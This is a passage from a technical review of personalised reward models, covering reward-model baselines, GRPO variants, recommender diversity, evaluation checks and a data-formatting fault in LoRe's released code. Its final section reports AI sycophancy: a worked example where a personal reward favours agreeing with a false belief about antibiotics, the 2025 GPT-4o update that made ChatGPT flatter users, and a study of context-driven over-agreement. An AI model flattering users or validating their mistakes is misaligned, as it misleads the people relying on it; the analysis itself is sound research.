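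A conventional reward model has to read every draft from the beginning, even though the language model has just written it. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September 2026) avoids this by separating the understanding of text from the scoring. It takes three lists of numbers from the language model's last layer, one each for the request, the user's profile and the draft, and a network with 2.8 million weights turns them into a score. The network is trained on 64 drafts per prompt, each labelled with its ROUGE-L against the user's real text. Standardising the labels within each set of 64 removes the difference between easy and hard prompts, so the training doesn't reward the network for predicting that difference.

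Four general-purpose reward models of 7 to 8 billion weights, which also saw the user's profile, served as baselines for this ranker. Across nine datasets, the best of them captured at most 23% of a perfect selector's gain from 64 drafts, and on two datasets its choices were worse than a single random draft. The small ranker beat all four on every dataset, by 0.010 to 0.048 in ROUGE-L. An 8-billion-weight model fine-tuned on the same task did better, capturing 22% to 70% of the possible gain, compared with 12% to 66% for a 30-million-weight version of the ranker. No real selector should be expected to reach 100%, because the perfect selector sees the reference answer and benefits from chance matches in wording.

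The savings are large for short texts. For 64 drafts on one graphics processor, the measured times were:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Writing 64 short drafts | 0.65 seconds |
| Scoring them with a general reward model | 2.38 seconds |
| Extracting the lists of numbers in a separate pass | 0.13 seconds |
| Scoring them with the small ranker | 0.0001 seconds |

A service that saved the numbers it computed while writing the drafts could skip the separate scoring pass. For long answers, writing 64 drafts takes about 11 seconds, so best-of-64 is slow even when scoring takes little compute.

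The ranker can also guide a single response. When the language model's next-token prediction is uncertain, the method shifts the token scores in the direction that would raise the ranker's prediction. On most datasets, the result was about as good as the best of one to four drafts. The ranker may contribute little to this result, because the guided response always takes the highest-scoring token, while the drafts are randomly sampled. The sensitivity tests include no run with the ranker switched off, but making the method intervene much less often, or with a fifth of the strength, changed ROUGE-L by about 0.005 at most.

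The most important result for personalisation comes from a swap test on the three datasets of product and place recommendations. Ma and colleagues gave each user another user's fitted weights or examples and chose again from the same drafts. ROUGE-L changed by 0.0008 or less for every trained method, including VPL, PReF, LoRe and their own ranker. They attribute this to the user's profile already being in the prompt when the language model wrote the drafts, which made the drafts personal before scoring. On this evidence, the ranker mainly learned what separates human-written texts from typical model output. In contrastive terms, it improved the population baseline and contributed almost no personal deviation.

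### Training on the score

Reinforcement learning moves the cost to training. A single language model can still serve everyone if its prompt contains the user's history, and it then needs only one draft per answer. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm computes

(reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

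It then makes responses with positive values more likely and the others less likely. The subtraction is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not remove preferences that all users share.

In November 2026, Li and colleagues published the clearest study of how that shared preference affects training, using product recommendations. Their method of subtracting an average over shoppers was an example in the section on baselines. They trained language models with 0.5 billion parameters to name the next product a shopper would buy. The reward came from SASRec, an established recommender that scores every product for a given purchase history. They trained separate models on the whole score, on the product's average score over 4,000 sampled histories, and on the whole score minus that average.

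They counted how many different products appeared in first place across all test shoppers. They also measured the hit rate, the share of shoppers whose real next purchase was among the top ten recommendations. In the main setting, Amazon beauty products with "Semantic IDs", each product's name is a short code derived from its description. With "Atomic IDs", every product has a token of its own. Each cell gives the number of distinct top products, with the hit rate in brackets:

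| Training reward | Beauty, Semantic | Sports, Semantic | Beauty, Atomic | Sports, Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,317 (0.0851) | 840 (0.0473) | 857 (0.0899) | 463 (0.0487) |
| Whole score | 837 (0.0843) | 169 (0.0418) | 544 (0.0888) | 168 (0.0496) |
| Average alone | 32 (0.0318) | 15 (0.0306) | 346 (0.0816) | 130 (0.0440) |
| Residual alone | 1,830 (0.0813) | 699 (0.0433) | 829 (0.0904) | 266 (0.0506) |
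| Standardised residual | 1,915 (0.0818) | 1,652 (0.0464) | 874 (0.0903) | 366 (0.0513) |
| Matching the real purchase | 1,659 (0.0876) | 788 (0.0495) | 953 (0.0925) | 406 (0.0501) |

In the main setting, training on the whole score removed more than a third of the distinct top products but hardly changed the hit rate. The rate fell from 0.0851 to 0.0843, a difference of about 13 of the 15,750 test shoppers. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the loss of variety. Training on the average alone left only 32 distinct products in first place across all those shoppers. Training on the residual raised the number to 1,830 but produced about 60 fewer hits than the model had before training.

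When SASRec ranked the beauty catalogue directly, 3,407 different products came first for at least one shopper, so the narrowing happens while the language model learns from SASRec's scores. A plausible reason is that a high average pushes the model in the same direction for every shopper, so those updates add up, while the updates from individual tastes partly cancel. Training with random rewards did not cause the narrowing, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain it.

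Li and colleagues also varied the weight of the average in the reward. They used α times the average plus the residual, which ranks products the same way as a contrast weight of λ = 1/α. On beauty products with Semantic IDs, the number of distinct top products rose from 358 at α = 2 (λ = 0.5) to 837 at α = 1 and 1,830 at α = 0, where the reward is the residual alone. Correcting only the 10% of products with the highest averages recovered 63% to 77% of the full benefit across the four settings.

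Scoring by the deviation alone can favour something nearly everyone dislikes. That risk is smaller here because the language model had already learned from purchase histories before reinforcement learning began. The KL penalty pulls the trained model towards that starting model, which therefore supplies a baseline even when the reward doesn't. The penalty was weak in these runs, but the starting model still determined which products the algorithm encountered.

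### Standardising the residual

Subtracting the average leaves some products with a much wider spread of scores than others. Standardisation divides each residual by the product's standard deviation over the sampled histories, with a minimum divisor so that a tiny spread doesn't produce enormous rewards. Suppose a shopper has a residual of 2 for a perfume with a standard deviation of 4, and a residual of 1 for a hand cream with a standard deviation of 0.5. The perfume has the higher residual, but the hand cream has the higher standardised score, 2 compared with 0.5. The standardised reward measures how unusual the shopper's score is for that product, and it may rank products in an order that no value of λ would produce.

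Standardisation produced more variety than the plain residual in all four settings. The difference was largest on sports products with Semantic IDs, where standardisation gave 1,652 distinct top products and the plain residual gave 699. When the researchers replaced SASRec with three other kinds of recommender, both corrections still beat the whole score in every setting, and standardisation beat the plain residual in 14 of 16 combinations.

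The main result comes from the most favourable of the four settings. In the other three, training on the plain residual left the model with fewer distinct top products than before training, though more than training on the whole score did. With standardisation, the number fell below its starting point only on sports products with Atomic IDs. Neither correction reliably improved accuracy. In three of the four settings, rewarding the model for matching the shopper's real purchase gave a higher hit rate than rewarding it with any version of SASRec's score. One reason may be that SASRec is the weaker recommender. Its hit rate on beauty products was 0.0695, compared with 0.0851 for the language model it was supposed to improve.

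Subtracting a penalty based on how often people had bought each product is simpler and also did well. It gave 1,377 distinct top products in the main setting and kept the hit rate at 0.0852. But the two corrections gave more variety in every setting and do not require tuning the strength of a penalty.

### From catalogue items to free text

The average is easy to compute for a fixed catalogue. The beauty catalogue has 7,819 products, so 4,000 histories give about 31 million scores, which a small recommender can produce once before training. A chatbot's responses are new each time, so they can't be scored in advance. If each user's history goes in the reward model's prompt, averaging over 4,000 users takes 4,000 passes for each response, or 64,000 for a group of 16 responses. Sampling fewer users would take less compute but give a noisier average.

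LoRe and RBD need almost no extra computation, because scoring a response with the users' average weights gives the average score in one more multiplication. This makes the experiment practical for text, but the recommender study does not show how it would turn out.

The average also means something different in text. A product's high average often reflects popularity, and a shop loses little by recommending a less popular shampoo that suits the customer. For a chatbot's answer, a high average may mean that the answer is clear and correct. Training on the residual alone would remove the reward for those qualities, so only the language model's starting habits and the KL penalty would help preserve them. The equivalent of 32 products for everybody would be one style of answer for everybody, which is harder to detect because styles are harder to count than products. A cautious first test would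 lower the weight of the average without removing it, and would measure both the quality of the answers and how much they differ between users.

### Normalising by a user's own history

Two other 2026 methods subtract something personal from the reward, but for a different purpose. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (P-GRPO) sorts users into preference groups and replaces the average and standard deviation in GRPO's formula with those of all past rewards for the user's group.

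Suppose a preference group's past rewards average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and four new responses earn 0.40, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.52. GRPO compares the four with one another and gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so it discourages the first two. P-GRPO gives them 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2, and encourages all four because their rewards are above the group's past average. P-GRPO can stop easily pleased users from dominating training, but it can't remove a response's general popularity because it doesn't compare the response's score with the scores other users would give it.

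On a test of predicting the next film a person would watch, P-GRPO raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%. In a separate evaluation with four candidate films, it raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8%. Assigning people to groups at random removed the benefit, so the groups have to reflect real differences between people. The results for text are weaker. ROUGE-1 on book reviews rose only from 0.608 to 0.614 with the larger model, and ROUGE-L fell slightly. The groups in that test were the reviews' star ratings, which record an opinion of one book and are weak evidence of a person's lasting taste.

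Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, apply a similar idea to agents, which plan and use software tools. Their method, PARPO, gives each attempt at a task one reward for general quality and another for fit with the user. It normalises the quality reward within the current group of attempts, as GRPO does. From the personal reward it subtracts

max(current group's average, m_u − γ · s_u)

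and then divides by s_u. Here m_u and s_u are the running average and standard deviation of that user's past personal rewards, and γ is a fixed number. A weighted sum of the two results drives the training.

If a user's past rewards average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the current attempts average 0.3, and γ is 1, the method subtracts a baseline of 0.5. An attempt that scores 0.4 then counts as poor, although it is better than the others in its group. The paper describes the rule as keeping the baseline from drifting too far above the user's history, but taking a maximum keeps it from falling too far below.

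PARPO's personal reward is a full score rather than a deviation from what other people like, so its weighted sum only partly resembles a baseline plus λ times a deviation. Its reward model is designed to separate a user's own interests from conformity by giving unpopular items more weight when learning those interests. But it then adds the two parts back together, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't guarantee a real separation.

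In their tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, a language model rated the agents on personalisation, initiative and procedure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full system scored 0.771 and ordinary GRPO scored 0.723. Keeping the two rewards separate without using the user's history scored 0.725, so nearly all the benefit over GRPO came from the running average and standard deviation. Fifteen human experts also preferred the system's answers on 20 tasks, by the widest margin on relevance to the user. The language model's ratings are less convincing than the experts' preferences because the training reward also included a language model's evaluation. This raises the same problem of circular judging that Rezk and colleagues found in guided decoding.

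## Testing whether the personal part adds anything

A personalised reward model can beat an ordinary one without learning anything about individuals, because fitting it to many people's comparisons may only improve the population baseline. Total accuracy does not separate that improvement from the contribution of the personal part, but five checks can. In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues applied them to RBD, their method of splitting each user's weights into population weights and a deviation. The deviations added nothing measurable on two large collections of real people's choices.

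### The checks

The simplest check is to set every user's deviation to zero after fitting and measure held-out pairwise accuracy again. Any accuracy that remains comes from the baseline. For a method like LoRe, which has no separate deviation, developers can give every user the average weights instead. For a model that reads a user's history in its prompt, the fair comparison is with a second model trained without histories.

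An improvement over the zeroed model does not prove that the deviations are personal, because they may all correct the same mistake in the baseline. The second check therefore scores each user with someone else's deviation. The accuracies in this table are invented to show how the results combine:

| Baseline alone | With the user's own deviation | With another user's deviation | Likely explanation |
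|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 67% | The deviations contain no usable information |
| 67% | 70% | 70% | The deviations repair a fault in the baseline |
| 67% | 70% | 64% | The deviations capture individual taste |

In the last row, a user's own deviation beats another user's by six points but beats the baseline by only three, because using another user's deviation gives worse results than using the baseline alone. Developers should report both differences, since a service would normally fall back on the baseline rather than on another user's deviation.

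If both differences are zero, either the data contain no evidence of individual tastes or the method can't find it. To tell which, researchers add a known preference to the data and check whether the method recovers it.

The fourth check is whether researchers held out whole prompts when they split the data. One answered prompt often yields several pairs, each matching the same chosen response against a different rejected one. If a random split puts some of these pairs in the training data and others in the test data, the model can score well by memorizing which response won.

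Finally, researchers can test on people who were not in the training data. They freeze the shared part of the model, fit a deviation to a few of the new user's comparisons, and compare the result with the baseline alone. Of the five tests, this is the closest to how a service would use the model.

### RBD on real people's choices

Eldagla and colleagues took 200 users from Community Alignment who had at least 50 usable pairs in English. The median user had 225 pairs, and the test set held 9,010. They also used 1,029 users from PRISM, with 15,754 test pairs in total and a median of 15 per user. PRISM has about a tenth as much data per person, so a null result there is less informative. The null result on Community Alignment is more surprising, because Zhang and colleagues designed that dataset for learning diverse preferences.

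On Community Alignment, the base reward model, an existing model that has no information about the users, predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. With five or more shared directions, RBD was 3.0 points more accurate than the base model and LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate. LoRe had largely memorised its training pairs, predicting 99.5% of them but only 61% of the test pairs. RBD predicted 72.5% of the training pairs and 67% of the test pairs.

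Setting every deviation to zero lowered RBD's accuracy by 0.0007 (standard deviation 0.0019 across fits), or about six of the 9,010 test pairs, so the whole 3.0-point gain came from a better baseline. Replacing users' own directions with other people's also made practically no difference on either dataset.

Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from the deviations at any of the nine penalty strengths they tried, from 0 to 16, so too strong a penalty doesn't seem to explain the result. They also found no gain when they looked separately at the 141 users with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250.

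The run without a penalty is weaker evidence than it looks. If the baseline kept its own small penalty, the best fit would move everything from the baseline into the deviations, because that would remove the remaining penalty without changing any predictions. Setting the deviations to zero would then leave a model that gives every response the same score. But accuracy changed by only 0.12 points, so training must have stopped well short of the best fit. Stopping early also restrains the deviations.

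The test on new users does not depend on how the fit divides the weights. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared part on 140 of the Community Alignment users, froze it, and adapted it to the other 60:

| Comparisons from the new user | Baseline alone | With a fitted deviation | Difference (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.24 ± 1.29 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.14 ± 0.97 points |
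| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.34 ± 0.36 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.53 ± 0.34 points |

Adaptation never beat the population direction, though with only three repetitions, its loss at five comparisons could be chance. The baseline alone beat the base reward model by 2.9 points on these 60 new users, almost exactly its advantage on the people it had trained on. The test is limited because the new users' deviations could use only the directions that RBD had already learned, which may not describe any real differences in taste.

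The population direction is specific to its dataset. When fitted on PRISM and tested on Community Alignment, it predicted 59.8% of choices, while the base reward model predicted 63.6% on the same pairs. A direction fitted on Community Alignment predicted 70.5% of the same choices. The 70.5% comes from a separate fit on a single split and is well above the 67% in the main experiment, so the size of the shared gain is less certain than its small standard deviation suggests.

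### How strong a taste the test could detect

To show that RBD can find individual tastes, Eldagla and colleagues built 60 simulated users. Each user liked a few of ten properties of a response and disliked a few others. All 60 judged responses from the same pool of 1,200, written for 60 prompts, which gave 14,400 comparisons. The pool had to be shared because, if every user had judged responses written specially for them, a single direction that detected such responses could have predicted everyone's choices.

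In one run, the base reward model predicted 48% of the simulated choices, a single shared direction predicted 52%, and each user's own direction predicted 91%. Across four runs, a user's own direction was on average 40 points more accurate than another user's. But only about half of the fitted directions were closer to their own user's planted direction than to anyone else's, so accurate prediction did not guarantee that RBD had identified the right taste.

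The simulated users were also easier to learn from than people. They never made mistakes, and the researchers discarded pairs between which a user was nearly indifferent. A second test therefore planted a preference in PRISM's real responses, in three steps:

1. Pick a direction in the 4,096 numbers that describe a response, and remove whatever differences between chosen and rejected responses already lay along it.
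2. Divide the users into two groups with opposite tastes.
3. Add an artificial difference along the direction, so that one group's chosen responses score higher on it and the other group's score lower.

With 15 comparisons per user and no planted signal, accuracy was 54%. With a planted signal half as long as the typical difference between two responses, accuracy rose to 83%. Users' own directions then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single shared direction.

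The planted signal was very strong. A typical difference between two responses has a component of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length along a randomly chosen direction. The planted component was half the length, 32 times the typical size. The test shows that 15 comparisons are enough to find a taste this strong, but a real taste could be far weaker. Weakening the planted signal until RBD stopped finding it would give a detection limit and make the null result much easier to interpret.

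Pairwise accuracy can also miss mild tastes, because it changes only when a deviation reverses the predicted order of two responses. In the earlier example with a population weight of 0.85 for brevity, 70% of people choose the shorter of two answers. For a user with a deviation of −0.50, the total weight is 0.35 and the probability of choosing the shorter answer is 59%. The model still predicts the shorter answer, so the deviation doesn't improve accuracy, but it lowers the average Bradley–Terry loss on such pairs by about 0.03. A study can detect such deviations by reporting the loss as well as accuracy.

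Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion from the null result to what RBD can recover with one frozen reward model, linear directions and these two datasets. They say that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist. The frozen reward model is a particular concern because it may not encode the features on which people differ.

### The formatting fault in LoRe's code

To compare RBD with LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues ran the code that LoRe's developers had released, and they found a fault in how it prepares the data. The code stores a chosen response as plain text but a rejected response as a list. The chosen response might therefore reach the reward model as

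Try the blue one.

and the rejected one as

['Try the red one.']

In 151 of 12,999 conversation turns, there was no rejected response, and the code supplied an empty pair of brackets instead. A model could pick the preferred response in those turns by detecting the brackets.

When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way and dropped the empty ones, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the base reward model. According to their paper, private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that this fault explains the higher accuracy published for LoRe. LoRe can also pull its shared directions towards the base reward model's scoring direction, but the released code loaded numbers from an unrelated internal layer instead, a mistake Eldagla and colleagues also corrected.

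Swapping users' weights would have exposed the formatting fault immediately. All of LoRe's shared directions had converged on the one that detected the formatting, so any user's weights would have predicted any other user's choices almost perfectly. Testing on held-out prompts or new users would not have exposed the fault, because the brackets marked rejected responses throughout the data.

The fault is in the released data preparation, not in LoRe's method, so it does not affect studies that prepared their own data correctly. It could inflate the accuracy of every method trained on those files, including LoRe's competitors. A LoRe accuracy from another paper is therefore safe to quote only after checking how that paper formatted its responses. Near-perfect accuracy on real people's choices is itself a warning sign, since people are rarely so consistent.

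### A routing study with a larger personal effect

Another study from November 2026, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026), found that knowing the user matters a great deal in routing, which means choosing between several language models' responses to a prompt. The baseline was to always serve the one model that users like best on average. A router that used only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54% against this baseline, compared with 65% for a router that also used the user's preferences. Since 50% would mean no improvement, the user's preferences account for 11 of the 15 points gained.

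The study's other results show limits to what routing adds. Stating the user's preferences in the default model's prompt worked about as well as personalised routing, and combining the two worked better than either. The router chose between finished responses, so a service would have to pay for several and discard all but one. Picking a model before any had written a response worked less well, because the router had to predict what each would write.

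RBD's test compared predictions with people's real choices. Zervas instead estimated users' preferences and used those estimates to evaluate the routers, so the 65% is a prediction of what users would choose.

As with guided decoding, predicted win rates can be too high when the same estimates are used to choose a response and to grade it. Suppose ten models write equally good responses for a user, and the errors in the user's estimated rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest estimate will be about 0.62 above the default's on average, and the predicted win rate will be about 64%, although the true rate is 50%. This is a reason to train a router and its grader on separate comparisons, or to have users judge the selected responses themselves, though it does not show that the published figure is inflated.

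A router also has more options than a model that ranks two responses. A small difference in taste may not reverse the order of a given pair, but it can change which of many responses comes first. *TasteRoute* (2026), a study of video generation, shows how the range of options matters. It graded routers against annotators' own rankings of videos. A personal router did about as well as a generic one when the budget was below $1.10 per video, and better when the budget was higher. With a cap of $0.50, the annotator's preferred generator was too expensive in about 20% of cases.

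The personal router in that study also needed about ten labelled groups of videos to overtake a pooled router, and it was still improving at the largest training size. With fewer groups, the pooled router did better, much as the population direction did in RBD's test on new users. This is evidence that individual taste can be learned, though taste in videos may vary more than taste in chatbot answers.

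*Routeability Before Routing* (2026) argues that researchers should first check whether a set of prompts and models leaves a router anything to learn. If one model is nearly the best on every prompt, or if many models tie, even an excellent router will barely beat the best single model. The prompt-only router's low result of 54% may therefore reflect the models in the pool more than prompts in general. Similarly, personal rewards can't help if users agree about nearly every pair in the dataset.

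Part of the disagreement may also come from how the models represent preferences. RBD uses only which response a person chose, encoded as numbers from a frozen reward model. One approach in the routing study describes the user's preferences in words, which can include the reason for a choice.

Research on recommender systems suggests that this difference can be large. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 product descriptions and a user's past reviews, and with no further training it ranked products about as well as a conventional recommender trained on roughly a million interactions. The number of interactions the recommender needed to match GPT-5 ranged from 0.3 million to 10 million across six datasets from Amazon and Goodreads. Language models also extracted lists of product characteristics and of each user's stated preferences from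 the text, and these lists predicted choices just as well as the text did.

Cruz and colleagues explain this by noting that a click records one choice, while a review describes characteristics that many products share. Combining reviews and interactions worked better than using either alone. But keen readers put far more personal detail in their reviews than most people give a chatbot, so the result shows what a good description can provide when a service has one, which it usually won't.

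On the present evidence, the studies are compatible. RBD shows that a small linear deviation, fitted to existing comparisons, did not help predict real people's choices. The routing study suggests that choosing among varied responses with a good estimate of the user's preferences could help considerably. If the first two checks were applied to the routers, using average preferences would show how much of the 65% comes from a better baseline, and using another user's preferences would show how much is individual.

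### A benchmark built from personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tries to remove general quality from the test so that only personal fit is left. It starts from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question comes with several criteria describing what the user wanted from the answer. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the first response higher.

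Human annotators rated both sets of responses from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, the chosen responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across the three subjects and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. The chosen responses also scored higher for helpfulness, averaging 4.89 to 4.97 against 4.30 to 4.55, so the ratings do not quite support the paper's description of the two sets as equal in general quality. A model can therefore gain some accuracy by picking the more helpful response without considering the user.

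In the paper's main test, the best reward model reached an accuracy of only 75.94%, but the models received no information about the user. Ma and colleagues left it out because ordinary reward models have not learned to use it. The result therefore measures how well a population baseline does on this benchmark. It does fairly well because personal criteria overlap with general ones. For example, one user's criteria included advice on communicating with a supervisor, which most people would also consider good advice.

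When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the criteria directly, it chose correctly 97.8% to 99.1% of the time. This shows the pairs are clear, although the same model had written the responses to fit or avoid those criteria. The result does not show that a reward model could work out the criteria from a user's past questions.

Ma and colleagues tested separately whether personal information improves accuracy. Adding a user's past questions to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. Training a second model to infer the user's likely criteria from those questions recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without a history. They also trained five kinds of reward model with and without a user profile. The profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter language model but lowered it in 10 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

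These comparisons are less clean than setting a deviation to zero. According to the paper's description of the training, two of the five methods still received some user context in the version labelled as having no profile. The experiments also don't test what happens when a method is given another user's profile. Because each user appears only once, the benchmark can't test methods such as LoRe and PReF in their usual form, with several comparisons per person.

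Style may account for some of the accuracy. A simple classifier that counted only function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the chosen response 61% to 65% of the time. That is well above chance and not far below many of the reward models, although Ma and colleagues take it as evidence against a stylistic shortcut. In the benchmark's favour, rewording all the responses changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about two points.

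The benchmark's main selling point is that it predicts the quality of answers, which ranking accuracy had failed to do in the experiments with guided decoding. Ma and colleagues used six reward models in two ways. They picked the best of 16 drafts from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and they trained that model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Another language model then scored how well the answers met each user's criteria, from 0 to 1. Averaged over the three subjects, the results were:

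| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The model with the highest benchmark accuracy also produced the best answers, but the model with the lowest accuracy came second. Spearman's rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

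Six models are too few to establish a link. A random ordering of six would reach a correlation of 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The two correlations also depend heavily on a single model, and dropping the smallest InternLM2 model would raise them to 0.70 and 0.90. The paper also reports a measure that gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking. The benchmark scores above 0.9 on this measure, mainly because it puts the right model first.

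PPO with two of the six reward models lowered the language model's score below the 0.136 it had before training. The researchers had set the KL penalty to zero, which may have contributed. The reward models again had no information about the user, so the experiment tests whether a good population baseline leads to answers that satisfy personal criteria, and does not test a personal deviation.

### What simulated users can show

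Simulated users help test a method because researchers know their true preferences. Experiments with them can show whether a fitted model recovers those preferences, how many comparisons it needs, and which mistakes make it fail. RBD used planted preferences in this way, and LoRe's failure with a single direction would have been hard to diagnose on real data.

Such tests are stricter when a model can't guess a user's preferences from a stereotype. A language model asked to play a retired teacher may choose what its training data associate with retired teachers, and a personalised model can guess those choices from the same stereotype. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, avoid this by assigning simulated users' style preferences through a hidden, random mapping, so a method can succeed only by learning from the user's history. Routing was the most reliable of the approaches they tested,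 which supports the idea behind the routing study but doesn't show how large the effect is in people.

A simulation can't establish how much real people differ, because its designers choose how much the simulated users differ. Zollo and colleagues found that language models playing personas have more uniform preferences than people do, so they built their users from reward models instead. More varied users make personalisation look more useful, but they aren't necessarily more realistic. Simulated users also tend to be consistent, while people get tired, change their minds and choose between answers they can barely tell apart.

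Replacing human judges with a language model adds another problem, because the model can overrate personalised responses. *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (Language Interaction Lab, 2026) draws on 550 real conversations and about 19,000 human judgements. People rated personalised responses no better than generic ones, while language models acting as judges rated the same responses highly. Before writing anything, the systems had already extracted unreliable facts about users from the conversations and treated two to three times too many of them as relevant to the request.

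A study like PReF's would test the personal part directly on people if it added the second check, a control that PReF's study lacked. Each person would choose between two answers selected from the same drafts, one using their own deviation and the other using a stranger's.

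## Keeping shared standards while the personal part varies

A personal reward can predict a user's choices perfectly and still favor a bad answer, because people sometimes prefer wrong answers. Suppose someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds asks a chatbot to confirm it. A polite correction has a baseline score of 1.5, and a cheerful agreement has −0.6. This user's deviations are 0.2 for the correction and 2.5 for the agreement. With a contrast weight of λ = 1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.9, so the agreement scores higher, as it does for any λ above 0.91.

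Earlier, an excessive contrast weight led to a response that the user disliked. Here the weight is right and the user prefers the agreement. Only the shared score rewarded accuracy, and the user's deviation outweighed it. Refusals of harmful requests can be outweighed in the same way, since the person asking would usually rather have the help.

### Eight methods compared

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures both how well reward models fit individual users and what happens to their shared standards. Its three datasets differ in how much users disagree. In P-SOUPS, six synthetic users have opposing preferences about expertise, detail and style, and at least one user dissents on every pair. In the Reddit summaries data, five annotators disagree on 49% of pairs. In the PersonalLLM data, eight reward models stand in for users and disagree on 87% of pairs.

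The comparison covers eight methods, two of which do not personalise. With the most training data, their accuracy was:

| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Pooled reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Similar past comparisons in a language model's prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| One model that reads the user's ID number | 72% | 61% | 50% |
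| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| Group Preference Optimization (GPO) | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| One reward model per user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Personalized RM | 88% | 68% | 86% |

Personalized RM comes from the paper that proved the majority-voting lemma. It learns a code for each user and trains on a mixture of two losses, one using that code and the other a generic code shared by everyone. By learning from all users together, it beat separate models by two points on PersonalLLM and six on the other two datasets. This advantage depends on having enough data. With only 1,000 training samples on P-SOUPS, it scored 55%, while separate models scored 74%.

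Averages also hide the results for the one PersonalLLM user who usually disagreed with the majority. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of that user's choices, Personalized RM 57%, and the user's own model 71%. VPL had the same accuracy as the pooled model, to the percentage point, for all eight users, as would happen if it had learned to ignore the user code.

GPO adapted best to new users. It uses a form of meta-learning, training a small network on many users' data to predict choices from a few example comparisons. With 30 comparisons from a new PersonalLLM user it reached 83% accuracy, and with 100 it reached 85%, the same as a separate model trained on that user's full dataset. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's comparisons gave only 71% to 73%, slightly worse than using the pooled model unchanged. Real people would probably need to supply more comparisons because they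 are less consistent.

To check shared standards, Dong and colleagues ran RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score good answers above bad ones. They report detailed results for three methods:

| Model | Safety, PersonalLLM | Reasoning, PersonalLLM | Safety, P-SOUPS | Reasoning, P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Pooled | 83% | 75% | 70% | 58% |
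| Reads the user's ID number | 83% | 75% | 70% | 54% |
| One model per user | 88% | 83% | 82% | 77% |

On the Reddit summaries, the only fall of more than a point was the pooled model's five-point loss on safety.

The paper's main claim, that personalisation lowers safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%, does not quite match these figures. On P-SOUPS, the model that reads ID numbers lost the most, falling 22 points on safety and 30 on reasoning, while separate models lost 10 and 7. The pooled model lost more than twice as much as the separate models even though it doesn't personalise at all, so contradictory training data may explain the damage better than the "personalization tax" Dong and colleagues describe. The two models that lost the most predicted only about half of the choices on P-SOUPS, so fine-tuning apparently damaged their existing abilities without adding useful ones. The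 detailed results leave out Personalized RM, the most accurate method, so its effect on safety and reasoning is unknown.

A contrastive reward can avoid this kind of damage by freezing the baseline, because setting λ to 0 then restores the original scores. A large deviation can still outweigh the frozen baseline, as in the antibiotics example.

### Agreement with users' mistakes

In April 2025, a large-scale failure of this kind occurred when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings were pooled across users, so the case does not involve personal deviations, but it shows what can happen when approval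 gains weight against other standards. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

Information about a user can have a similar effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. Five models then answered ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as over-agreeable only if it never suggested that the user was at fault.

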